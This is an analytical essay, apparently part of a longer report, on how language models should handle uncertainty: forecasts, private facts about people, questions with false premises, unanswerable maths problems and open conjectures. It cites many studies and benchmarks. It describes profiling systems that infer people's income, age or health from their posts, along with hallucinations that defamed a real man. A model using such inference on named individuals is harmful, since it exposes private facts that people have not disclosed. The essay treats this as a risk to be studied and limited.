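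Search closes much of the gap between models and human forecasters. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of the site's own bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news service, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Many of those people answered only a few questions. Against the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot also ranked 33rd, a little below the middle. It was well short of the best forecasters, but its forecasts would still be useful to someone who would otherwise guess.

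Some questions can be forecast with little or no recent news. A model without search can estimate the chance of rain in Rome next Easter from decades of weather records, enough of which will be in its training data. It is much less able to forecast the rail strike, because it may not know that the union has called a ballot. It can still say how often similar disputes end in strikes, give the date at which its information stops, and tell the user to check whether the union has called a ballot. If the user then pastes in a news report or a market price, the model has better evidence, though the ForecastBench results suggest that it should be slow to depart from the price.

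## Should a model estimate private facts about a person?

Somebody already knows a private fact, unlike the result of a future strike vote. A nurse knows her own salary, and so do her employer and her bank. A model that can't find the figure can therefore often refer the user to someone who knows it. But the nurse may not want the user to know her salary, a concern that doesn't arise when forecasting the weather.

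### Whose fact is it?

If the fact is about the user, the model can usually ask. When someone wants to know how much they could borrow for a house, the model could estimate their income from their job, but asking takes seconds and gets the exact figure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider how far their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. If the user would rather not say, the model can list what people on several different incomes could borrow. Estimating makes more sense for facts the user doesn't know either, such as how many calories they burned on a walk.

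If the fact is about someone else, such as a neighbour's income, asking is harder. The neighbour isn't in the conversation, so they can't correct a mistake or object to the question.

An institution's secrets often resemble future events more than a person's private facts do. Suppose a manufacturer has released a new phone every September for ten years and won't confirm this year's date. Outsiders can forecast September with some confidence, and the release will show whether they were right. Even the managers who set the date are partly forecasting, because the factory may fall behind. The vote tally of a papal conclave is harder to treat this way because no later event will reveal it. Some institutional secrets are also about people, such as a list of staff a company intends to dismiss.

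### A birthday and an age

Kalai and colleagues begin their paper on hallucination with a private fact about one of them. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Even someone who didn't know the date could tell that at least two were wrong, because the three answers differed.

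Right-or-wrong grading rewards random guesses at a person's birthday, but they are no use to anyone who wants to know the date. A user who believes such a guess and sends a card will pick the wrong day 364 times out of 365. Guessing would be worthwhile only if a right answer did more than 364 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. Stating the probability doesn't help either. An answer of "15 June, 0.3 percent" is well calibrated, but the user could have worked out that probability from the number of days in a year.

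An age range can be useful because there is often evidence to narrow it. Suppose a user knows only that a woman finished her doctorate in 2001. If she was between 25 and 35 then, as many people are, she is now between about 50 and 60. That range excludes most adult ages and is enough for someone who wants to know whether she is likely to retire soon. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast a bluffing student's "September 30" with the more honest "Sometime in autumn". Naming the season also requires evidence, though, because a random guess is right only about a quarter of the time.

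### Group estimates and named people

The age range relies on general facts about people with doctorates. Similarly, a model can use published pay scales to estimate that nurses in a city earn about 3,000 a month without revealing anything about a particular nurse. If the user adds that their neighbour Ana is a nurse there, 3,000 is still a reasonable estimate of her pay, and anyone who knew her job could have made it.

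If the model instead reads Ana's posts about rent, overtime and a second job and concludes that the hospital pays her 2,200, it is using what she has written to distinguish her from other nurses. The boundary between estimating for a group and estimating for a person is not always clear, because a group can be very small. If the village clinic has only one nurse, an estimate for "nurses at the village clinic" is an estimate of that nurse's pay.

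In an experiment in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), evidence about each person made age estimates more accurate, though more than half were still off by over five years. A program guessed the ages of 300 invented authors from a small sample of the numbers that a Qwen model had stored while processing their comments. The program saw no names or text. Its guesses were within five years for 47.7 percent of the authors, compared with 24.0 percent when the group's median age was used for everyone. The average error was 6.6 years, down from 11.3 with the median.

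### What models can infer from text

In the early 2010s, researchers were training programs to guess authors' age and gender from their writing. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer many more attributes. The models could do this without having memorised the text in training. *SPARC* (2026), which extends this research to transcribed speech, describes their test set as 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight attributes. Staab and colleagues didn't release the profiles because they were too sensitive, so later researchers built SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the role of invented people.

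In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 method with two successors. The original puts a person's whole posting history into one prompt and asks for a profile. AutoProfiler splits the job into several steps. Khan and colleagues' own system, GraphProfiler, first turns each post into a network of linked facts, such as a job, a university deadline or a worry about rent. It then searches the network separately for each attribute and cites the posts behind its answer.

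They tested all three on SynthPAI's eight attributes, which include income, occupation and place of birth, and on the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users. For the real users, they removed comments that stated the answer directly. They counted a prediction as correct if it gave an age range that included the true age, or a broader area that included the right place.

| Method | Invented people, eight attributes | Real users, age and sex | Real-user predictions completed |
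|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (2023) | 88.7% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% | 100% |

The newer systems were no more accurate than the 2023 method. AutoProfiler scored low on real users mostly because it couldn't finish processing long posting histories. GraphProfiler's advantage is that it shows which posts reveal a private attribute, typically about 3 percent of a real user's history. Given only those posts, a model could infer the attribute 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts. Someone who wanted to protect their privacy could delete a few posts instead of hundreds. All three methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may well do better.

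*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that basic classifiers could often beat a naive guess at a Reddit commenter's gender, country of origin or personality type, though the results depended on the attribute and the topic. So a developer can't prevent this kind of inference just by training a chatbot to refuse.

With less text, models can be confidently wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three students' handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The students were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, and the oldest joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match each answer to a student, using a list of the students' ages and genders. In a separate test, they had to estimate the ages without the list. The last column shows how often their estimate for the 17-year-old was within three years of the correct age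 or was a range that included it.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's age about right, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Random matching would get a third right. The three weakest models did about that well or slightly worse, yet they were more confident on average than Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model. In five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right.

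Lee chose only three texts, and chose them because they contradict stereotypes about age, so they can't show how often models misjudge ordinary writing. They do show that a model that guesses a user's age from one message, instead of asking, may mistake a formal style for maturity.

### Harm from wrong and right answers

A wrong answer about a person can be defamatory. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. None of that was true, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the rest more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

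A correct answer can harm someone by exposing a private fact. If a model correctly infers from a woman's posts that she is pregnant, her employer might find out before she is ready to say so. *Position* (2025) treats such inferences about bystanders as a separate threat from training data leaks, because language models make this kind of surveillance much easier for malicious users. It found that only 5.8 percent of the published research it examined dealt with this threat.

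The *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, lists risks that include discrimination based on accurate as well as inaccurate information. Three of the four offices involved found that OpenAI had failed to meet its legal duties on accuracy with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now retired. The company had tested the models on subjects such as maths and history, but had not checked the general accuracy of what they said about individuals.

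The finding was narrower in British Columbia. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that the accuracy rule there covered only outputs that someone used to make a decision about the person or disclosed to another organisation. That rule comes close to the test of whether an estimate affects a choice, except that here the choice affects someone other than the user. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy because its law is different. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but agreed to make changes.

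### The complaints in Europe

In Europe, the privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI over false personal information. Both rely on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and up to date.

The first complaint, from April 2024, also concerned a birthday. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure instead of saying it didn't have the information. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company had replied that this was impossible. By the time of the Canadian report two years later, OpenAI said it could block individual details about a public figure without blocking everything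 else about them.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was about Holmen. OpenAI warns users that output "may not always be accurate", and noyb (2025) argued that this amounts to admitting that its models can't meet the accuracy rule. The warning would have been little help to someone reading about Holmen, because it applied equally to his correct home town and the invented murders. In the complaint, noyb accepted that a newer version of ChatGPT with web search might be less likely to repeat the story.

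Neither complaint has led to a decision. Austria's regulator tried to settle the first, then concluded that the case was not its alone to decide. The case reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it as still pending two years and five months after filing. Ireland is also leading on the Norwegian complaint, which noyb listed as pending after a year and eight months.

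Italy had acted sooner, fining OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over issues including a data breach and its legal basis for training. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final action of its kind in Europe. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 because Ireland had become responsible for supervising OpenAI before Italy reached its decision. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land (2026).

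A model can forecast some institutional secrets, such as when Ireland will decide. PPC Land reports that only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and that an EU court had to intervene in January 2025 over a May 2018 complaint about Meta. Complaints against large technology companies are not typical cases, so 1.3 percent is only a starting point, but a model could reasonably give a low probability of a fine in the next few months.

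In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. An estimate that a model clearly labels as a guess doesn't fit easily into either category, so its legal status may be hard to determine.

### Would a calibrated probability solve the problem?

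A model can avoid some false statements about people by giving probabilities. "She is probably between 50 and 60" is not false if she turns out to be 62. An honest probability that Holmen had murdered his sons would have been tiny. But it would have been better not to mention murder at all, because even "a 0.01 percent chance that he killed his sons" links a named man to a crime for no reason.

Calibration is also hard to check for private facts, because researchers would need the true answers about people's health or income. Collecting those answers is intrusive, which is why much of this research uses invented people. Good calibration on SynthPAI would be only indirect evidence of good calibration on real people.

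A perfectly calibrated model could still invade people's privacy. Suppose 2 percent of a firm's employees have a certain illness, and a model reads their posts and gives some of them a 70 percent chance of having it. For every 100 employees given that estimate, a manager who sees it would rightly suspect about 70 of having an illness they wanted to keep private, and wrongly suspect the other 30. With better evidence, the model might give 95 percent instead, and the manager would rightly suspect about 95 of every 100 and wrongly suspect only about 5. That would mean fewer false suspicions but more people exposed. If the model gave everyone the firm's average of 2 percent, it would reveal nothing about any individual.

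The same information that improves the estimate's Brier score also makes it intrusive. Replacing the 2 percent base rate with a well-founded 70 percent improves the expected score by 0.68², or about 0.46. All of that gain comes from learning something about the employees that they hadn't told their manager.

The traveller worried about a strike could choose a threshold because they would suffer the consequences of a mistake. Here the manager gets the estimate and the employees bear most of the harm, so the manager's threshold is the wrong one to use. A threshold based on the model's confidence doesn't work well either. If the model answers only when it is fairly sure, the private facts it reveals will mostly be true. If it guesses when the evidence is weak and refuses when the evidence is strong, users will learn that a refusal probably means yes.

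A model should usually decline to estimate sensitive facts about a named person, however confident it is. In May 2026, as part of its commitments in Canada, OpenAI agreed to test a rule of this sort within six months. Its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' relatives who are minors and not public figures themselves, even if the information was on a current web page.

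A rule against estimating private facts shouldn't cover everything about a person. A politician's approximate age isn't private, and people can ask a model to guess things about themselves. Often the user only needs an estimate for a group. For example, someone who asks what Ana, a nurse, earns because they are thinking of becoming a nurse needs the local pay scale, which the model can provide without reading Ana's posts.

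## What if the thing asked about does not exist?

Ana's salary exists, even if a model shouldn't estimate it, but other questions ask about something that doesn't exist, such as the animal on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. "A lion, 30 percent" would be a bad answer, even at such a low probability, because it suggests there is a 70 percent chance that it's another animal.

### The present King of France

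Philosophers have argued for more than a century about statements with this fault. The standard example is "The present King of France is bald". Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that this is "plainly false" rather than nonsense, even though France has no king for it to be about. On his analysis, the statement combines the claims that France has a king, that it has only one, and that he is bald. The first is false, so the whole statement is too.

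Because France has no king, "The present King of France is bald" and "The present King of France is not bald" both seem false, although one of them ought to be true. Russell's solution was that "not" can apply to different parts of the second sentence. The sentence is false if it means "There is a king, and he isn't bald", but true if it means "It isn't the case that there is a bald king".

Peter Strawson objected in 1950 that someone who calls the king bald takes it for granted that there is a king, rather than asserting it. Since there is no king, he argued, the question of whether the statement is true "simply doesn't arise" (quoted in *Presuppositions, negation, and existence*). Lecture notes by Cohen (2008) explain that Russell took the statement to *entail* that there is a king, while Strawson took it to *presuppose* this.

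According to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell replied that how to use "false" was "purely a verbal question". Strawson's view also suits some sentences better than others. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions* gives the example "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which most people would call false after looking at the chair. A model can likewise answer "Did the King of France attend the summit?" with "No, France has no king", but it can't answer "What colour is the king's hair?" with a "no".

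On Russell's analysis, the chance that the king is bald and the chance that he has hair are both zero, and the chance that there is no king is 100 percent. On Strawson's view, one can ask about baldness only on the condition that there is a king. That conditional probability is the chance of a bald king divided by the chance of a king, and it is undefined because both are zero. Neither view allows "30 percent bald, 70 percent not", because those figures add up to 100 percent and leave no probability for there being no king.

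### In which year did she win the prize?

A question's premise is more often doubtful than certainly false. Suppose a user asks in which year a chemist won a particular prize, and the model estimates a 10 percent chance that she ever won it. If she did, the model estimates a 40 percent chance that the year was 1998, because her best-known work came out shortly before. Multiplying each year's probability by 10 percent gives the overall chance that she won in that year, which is 4 percent for 1998.

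| Possible answer | Probability if she won | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 40% | 4% |
| 1999 | 35% | 3.5% |
| Another year | 25% | 2.5% |
| She never won | – | 90% |

The honest answer for 1998 is 4 percent, the chance that Russell's version of the claim is true, namely that she won the prize and did so in 1998. The 40 percent figure is also sound, but it applies only if she won. A model that reports "1998, 40 percent" leaves out that condition, so the user can't tell that the model assigns a low probability to her having won at all.

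Across 100 questions like this one, the chemist would have won in about 10 cases, and 1998 would be the correct year in about four of them. A model that gave 1998 a 40 percent chance every time would be badly overconfident. But a researcher who first removed the 90 questions without an answer would find 1998 correct in four of the remaining 10 and call the model perfectly calibrated. Tests that include only answerable questions can't detect this overconfidence.

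The calculation gives a rule for when to answer. Let *s* be the chance that the premise is true and *c* the chance that the model's best answer is right if the premise is true. The answer is then right with probability *s* × *c*, and the correction "she never won" is right with probability 1 − *s*. If the user wants at least 75 percent confidence, the model should correct the premise when *s* is at most 25 percent and give the year when *s* × *c* is at least 75 percent. Otherwise, it should report both parts, for example "She probably won it, and if she did, 1998 is the most likely year".

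A model asked what year a chemist won a prize first has to estimate how likely it is that the prize exists and that the chemist won it. Its answer can't be more probable than these premises, and each uncertain premise lowers the limit further. If the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the prize existing, and a 90 percent probability to the chemist having won it if it does, no year can have a probability above 81 percent.

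### How often are premises false?

In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators checked whether the most upvoted reply to each question corrected something the question took for granted. They found false presuppositions in 25 percent of the questions.

In a sample of 50 questions with false presuppositions, only 6 percent were based on the mistaken belief that something existed. One was about what uses the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte disk, when the gap comes from two ways of counting bytes. More often, the thing existed but the question described it wrongly. An example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", since power plants don't store current. A model that checked only whether the things named in a question exist would miss most false premises.

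The share also depends on who is asking and what counts. An earlier study of the same forum put it at 10 percent because it left out partial corrections. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13 percent. With so few questions, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent.

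### Tests with invented names and nonsense

Researchers can be surer that a premise is false if they make it up. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used a program to recombine parts of real names and terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The program kept only those that never appeared in a collection of text containing over two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then asked models whether each thing existed, or asked a question that assumed it did. The table shows how often five of the 21 models treated an invented term as real.

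| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked about a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost always said a term didn't exist when asked directly, but usually gave a place for it when the question assumed it existed. A developer could therefore have the model check whether the thing exists before answering. This wouldn't always work, because for invented events and other named things, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly on the direct question (29 percent) as on the question about meaning.

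Some of these errors may result from flaws in the test. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could sensibly guess that the term means a skin reaction to the drug, but the test could count that guess as a hallucination. Responses that abstained weren't always accurate either. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found other false information in 11.

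How insistently a user states a false premise also matters. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims on average across the levels, and 37 to 70 percent at the most insistent level. Reasoning still helped somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 74 percent of false claims with reasoning and 69 percent without.

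This can be reconciled with *AbstentionBench*, which found that reasoning training made models abstain less. Sathyanathan and colleagues used claims that a model could often refute from what it had learned, so a good response was definite. Reasoning made the models more decisive, which helps when a model has the facts to refute a claim but hurts when it has to admit that something is missing.

A premise can also be too incoherent to refute with a fact. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Three language models judge whether each response clearly rejects the question. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports that models clearly rejected from 2 to 91 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, Qwen 3.5 reached 78 percent, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48 percent. A chat version of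 GPT-5.5, added to the *BullshitBench v2* repository in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the questions and partly challenged another 39.

The gaps between developers are too large to be noise, even though the judges disagree about a fifth of the time and one of them is the top-scoring Claude model. A bigger problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question, sensible or not, would get a perfect score.

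Newer models do much better when they can check the premise against a document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models for a figure that a long document didn't contain. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence 100 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 81 percent. A model can establish that something isn't in a document by reading all of it, but it can't search everything that has ever existed in the same way.

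### The cost of doubting every premise

If most premises are true, a model that too readily treats them as doubtful will do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues tested methods that extract a question's premises and check each one before answering. The methods that were better at catching false premises usually did worse on ordinary questions, because they also "corrected" true ones.

Most of the problem was in the checking step. On simple questions built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94 percent of false presuppositions but accepted only 76 percent of true ones. If it checked 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, 130 of them false, it would reject about 122 of the false presuppositions and about 206 of the 870 true ones, so only 37 percent of its rejections would be right. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31 percent of true presuppositions,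 and with the same mix, about 17 percent of its rejections would be right.

When 13 percent of questions had false premises, answering directly scored better overall than any of the checking methods. That result depends on treating a needless correction and a missed false premise as equally bad. For a patient who believes a myth about cancer treatment, the missed premise could be far worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that patients may also hold more false beliefs about cancer than chatbot users hold about everyday subjects.

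The problem is treating weak evidence as conclusive. In the first example, a rejection raises the chance that the premise is false from 13 to 37 percent. That would justify adding "I couldn't confirm that she won the prize" to the answer, but not telling the user that she didn't win it.

### Problems with a missing condition

Some questions are about real or well-defined things but lack a condition needed to answer them. For example, one competition problem defines an operation ⊗ by *a* ⊗ *b* = *a*²/*b* and asks for the value of an expression that uses it. If the definition were removed, the expression could have any value, and a probability that the answer is 0 would be meaningless.

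*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The weakest model gave that reply to 18 percent of the problems and the best to 52 percent. Some failures were invented answers, such as a total that included a $9.99 handling charge found nowhere in the problem. More often, the model kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after noting that information was missing.

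Liu and colleagues argue that the models recognised the flaw but failed to act on it. The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. On problems where a model had never finished, it correctly answered "I don't know" at least once in 53 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model. On problems where it had invented an answer, the range was 19 to 47 percent.

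They also trained probes on the models' internal activations to separate answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about answerability, but a probe could be detecting a side effect, such as the repetitive text that models produce when they are stuck.

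A third result shows only that models can find a flaw once someone has told them there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. When Liu and colleagues asked the interrupted models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, 81 to 99 percent of the explanations were correct, but the request presupposed that the problem was unanswerable.

In their remedy, after each stretch of reasoning, the probe estimates the chance that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing, tells the model not to make assumptions, and ends the reasoning so that the model has to reply. The table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

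| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable problems, before → after | Accuracy on answerable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

The gains are large, and the losses are at most seven of the 284 answerable problems. Both parts of the remedy matter. When the researchers ended the reasoning early without the warning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama abstained on only 26 percent of unanswerable problems and invented more answers than before. Even with the full method, Qwen3-14B gave the right reason for abstaining on only 69 percent of the problems, and about one in nine of its abstentions had a wrong explanation or none.

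A partial answer is sometimes better than "I don't know" when a problem is incomplete. In the problem with the invented handling charge, a television advertisement offers an appliance for three payments of $29.98. A model could say that the payments come to $89.94 and that any handling charge would be extra. That gives the user everything the problem supports and identifies the missing number. Liu and colleagues' method pushes the model to stop without giving this partial answer.

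### Obscure or invented?

When a math problem lacks a necessary condition, a model can detect that from the text of the problem. When a user asks about an unfamiliar prize, the text may offer no such clue, because a prize too obscure to appear in the model's training data looks much like one the user made up.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models the same kinds of question about invented artworks and research papers and about obscure real ones, such as works in local galleries. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess but too few to get it right. Jung and Gonen instead emphasise the similarity between the two cases. Models and question types with high abstention rates on invented names also tended to have high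 rates on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.76). Both findings can be true, because the two rates can rise and fall together even if one is always higher.

A model's failure to recall something is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist if the thing would be well known. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about when somebody won a prize, and in 130 of them the person never won. If the prize is famous, the model might fail to recall only 2 percent of the real wins, or about 17. Together with the 130 questions where there was no win, that makes 147 for which it recalls nothing, and only 12 percent of those involve a real win. This is close to the 10 percent in the chemist's case. If the prize is local, the model might fail to recall 80 percent of the real wins, or 696. Real wins would then make up 84 percent of the questions for which it recalls nothing, so answering "she never won" would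 usually be wrong.

Search can supply the missing evidence. If it would find 90 percent of the local wins that the model couldn't recall, an empty search leaves about 70 real wins against the 130 false premises, and the chance that the person won falls from 84 to 35 percent. But if the local press publishes little online and search would find only 30 percent of the wins, an empty result lowers the chance only to 79 percent. Jung and Gonen found that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, but they warn that in languages other than English it may wrongly suggest that real things don't exist. Some medical and security systems can't search the web at all.

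Search is better at establishing that something exists than at getting the details right, so a model that has found the prize still needs to check the list of winners before it gives a year. Fan and colleagues asked models research questions and checked the sources they cited. Without search, 39 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, such as a paper nobody could find. With search, only 7 percent did, but the cited source still failed to support the claim in about 30 percent of cases. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search reduced faulty references from 28 to 6 percent, but unsupported claims only from 74 to 52 percent.

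If the search finds nothing and the prize could be a local one, the model shouldn't give a year or deny that the prize exists. It can say that it found no record, explain that small prizes often have none online, and ask where the user heard of it. A link or the name of the awarding organisation would probably help establish whether the prize exists faster than more searching would.

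## Can a model put a probability on an unsolved or contested question?

A user might be able to settle whether an obscure prize exists by sharing a link. But nobody in 2025 could have looked up whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was true. People also can't look up where the COVID-19 virus came from, whether it is wrong to eat meat, or whether a language model is conscious. What a probability would mean for each of these questions depends on what we lack to answer it.

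| What is missing | Example | What a probability would mean | What could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | The Riemann hypothesis in 2025 | How far current knowledge supports a statement that is already true or false | A proof or a refutation |
| Decisive evidence | The origin of COVID-19 | How likely one account of a past event is | New evidence, which may never appear |
| Agreement on values | The ethics of eating meat | How confident someone is in a moral view | Nothing that all sides would accept |
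| An agreed concept | Whether a language model is conscious | Confidence in a theory combined with confidence about the model | Nothing, unless people first agree on a theory |

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

People do judge how likely unproved mathematical statements are, though this may seem odd because such statements aren't true by chance. Bernhard Riemann called his own hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, in a passage that computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Riemann put the search for a proof aside after a few failed attempts.

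A probability can describe what a person knows about a question whose answer is already fixed, such as whether a particular large number is prime. Around a large number *x*, roughly one whole number in ln(*x*) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with 100 digits, that is about one in 230, or 0.43 percent. Someone who notices that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 can raise the estimate to 1.6 percent, and a computer can then settle the question almost at once.

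A probability on an unsolved question can be understood as the best answer available with limited time and computing power. amacfie (2017), in *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?*, compares it to an approximation algorithm for a problem too hard to solve exactly. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, gives the example of a network with a single largest group of fully connected points. The network determines whether point 17 belongs to that group, but finding the group may take longer than anyone has.

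The rules of probability give every provable statement a probability of 100 percent, so a reasoner who followed them perfectly would never be unsure of a theorem. People and models can't do that, but they can still check that their probabilities are consistent with each other, and sometimes they can check their calibration. For example, about 43 of 10,000 random 100-digit numbers should be prime, and a computer can count how many are. Forecasts about famous conjectures are harder to score because there are few such conjectures and they have little in common.

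### What experts thought about P versus NP

The best-documented expert opinion on an open problem concerns P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers think it can't (P ≠ NP). The computer scientist Bill Gasarch reports the third of three polls on this question in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

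| Poll | Responses | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other or don't know | P ≠ NP, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 88% |

The last column barely changes, so the apparent sharp rise in confidence mostly reflects fewer people declining to choose. Gasarch suspects that fewer declined partly because the 2019 poll used an online form, which made respondents feel obliged to pick an answer, and partly because the field had matured.

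The share of experts who choose an answer is also not the probability that it is correct. If every researcher were 80 percent sure that P ≠ NP, all of them would vote for it and the poll would show 100 percent. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) reports that Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, put the probability of P ≠ NP at only 80 percent. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, thought this was nearly 20 points too low (*NP is Hard*, 2018). The poll would count both as votes for P ≠ NP, so a model that reports the poll's 88 percent as the probability has misread it. The result also depends on who counts as an expert, since 99 percent of those known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, against 87 percent of the rest.

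One question in the 2019 poll came closer to measuring strength of belief. It asked people who believed P ≠ NP whether they would change their minds if three eminent researchers told them that the problem had been solved, but not which way. About 80 percent stayed with P ≠ NP. Gasarch would have switched, because a single clever algorithm could prove P = NP tomorrow, while a proof of P ≠ NP seems far away. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that P ≠ NP but thinks a sudden solution is 100 times as likely if P = NP. The news would cut their odds in favour of P ≠ NP from 19:1 to 19:100, a probability of about 16 percent. So someone can consistently be confident in a conjecture and still expect news of an early solution to count against it.

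### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how a research version of Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related problem. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

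On 19 November, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. News broke the next morning that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the hypothesis with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the following day. Nobody has a readable version yet. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

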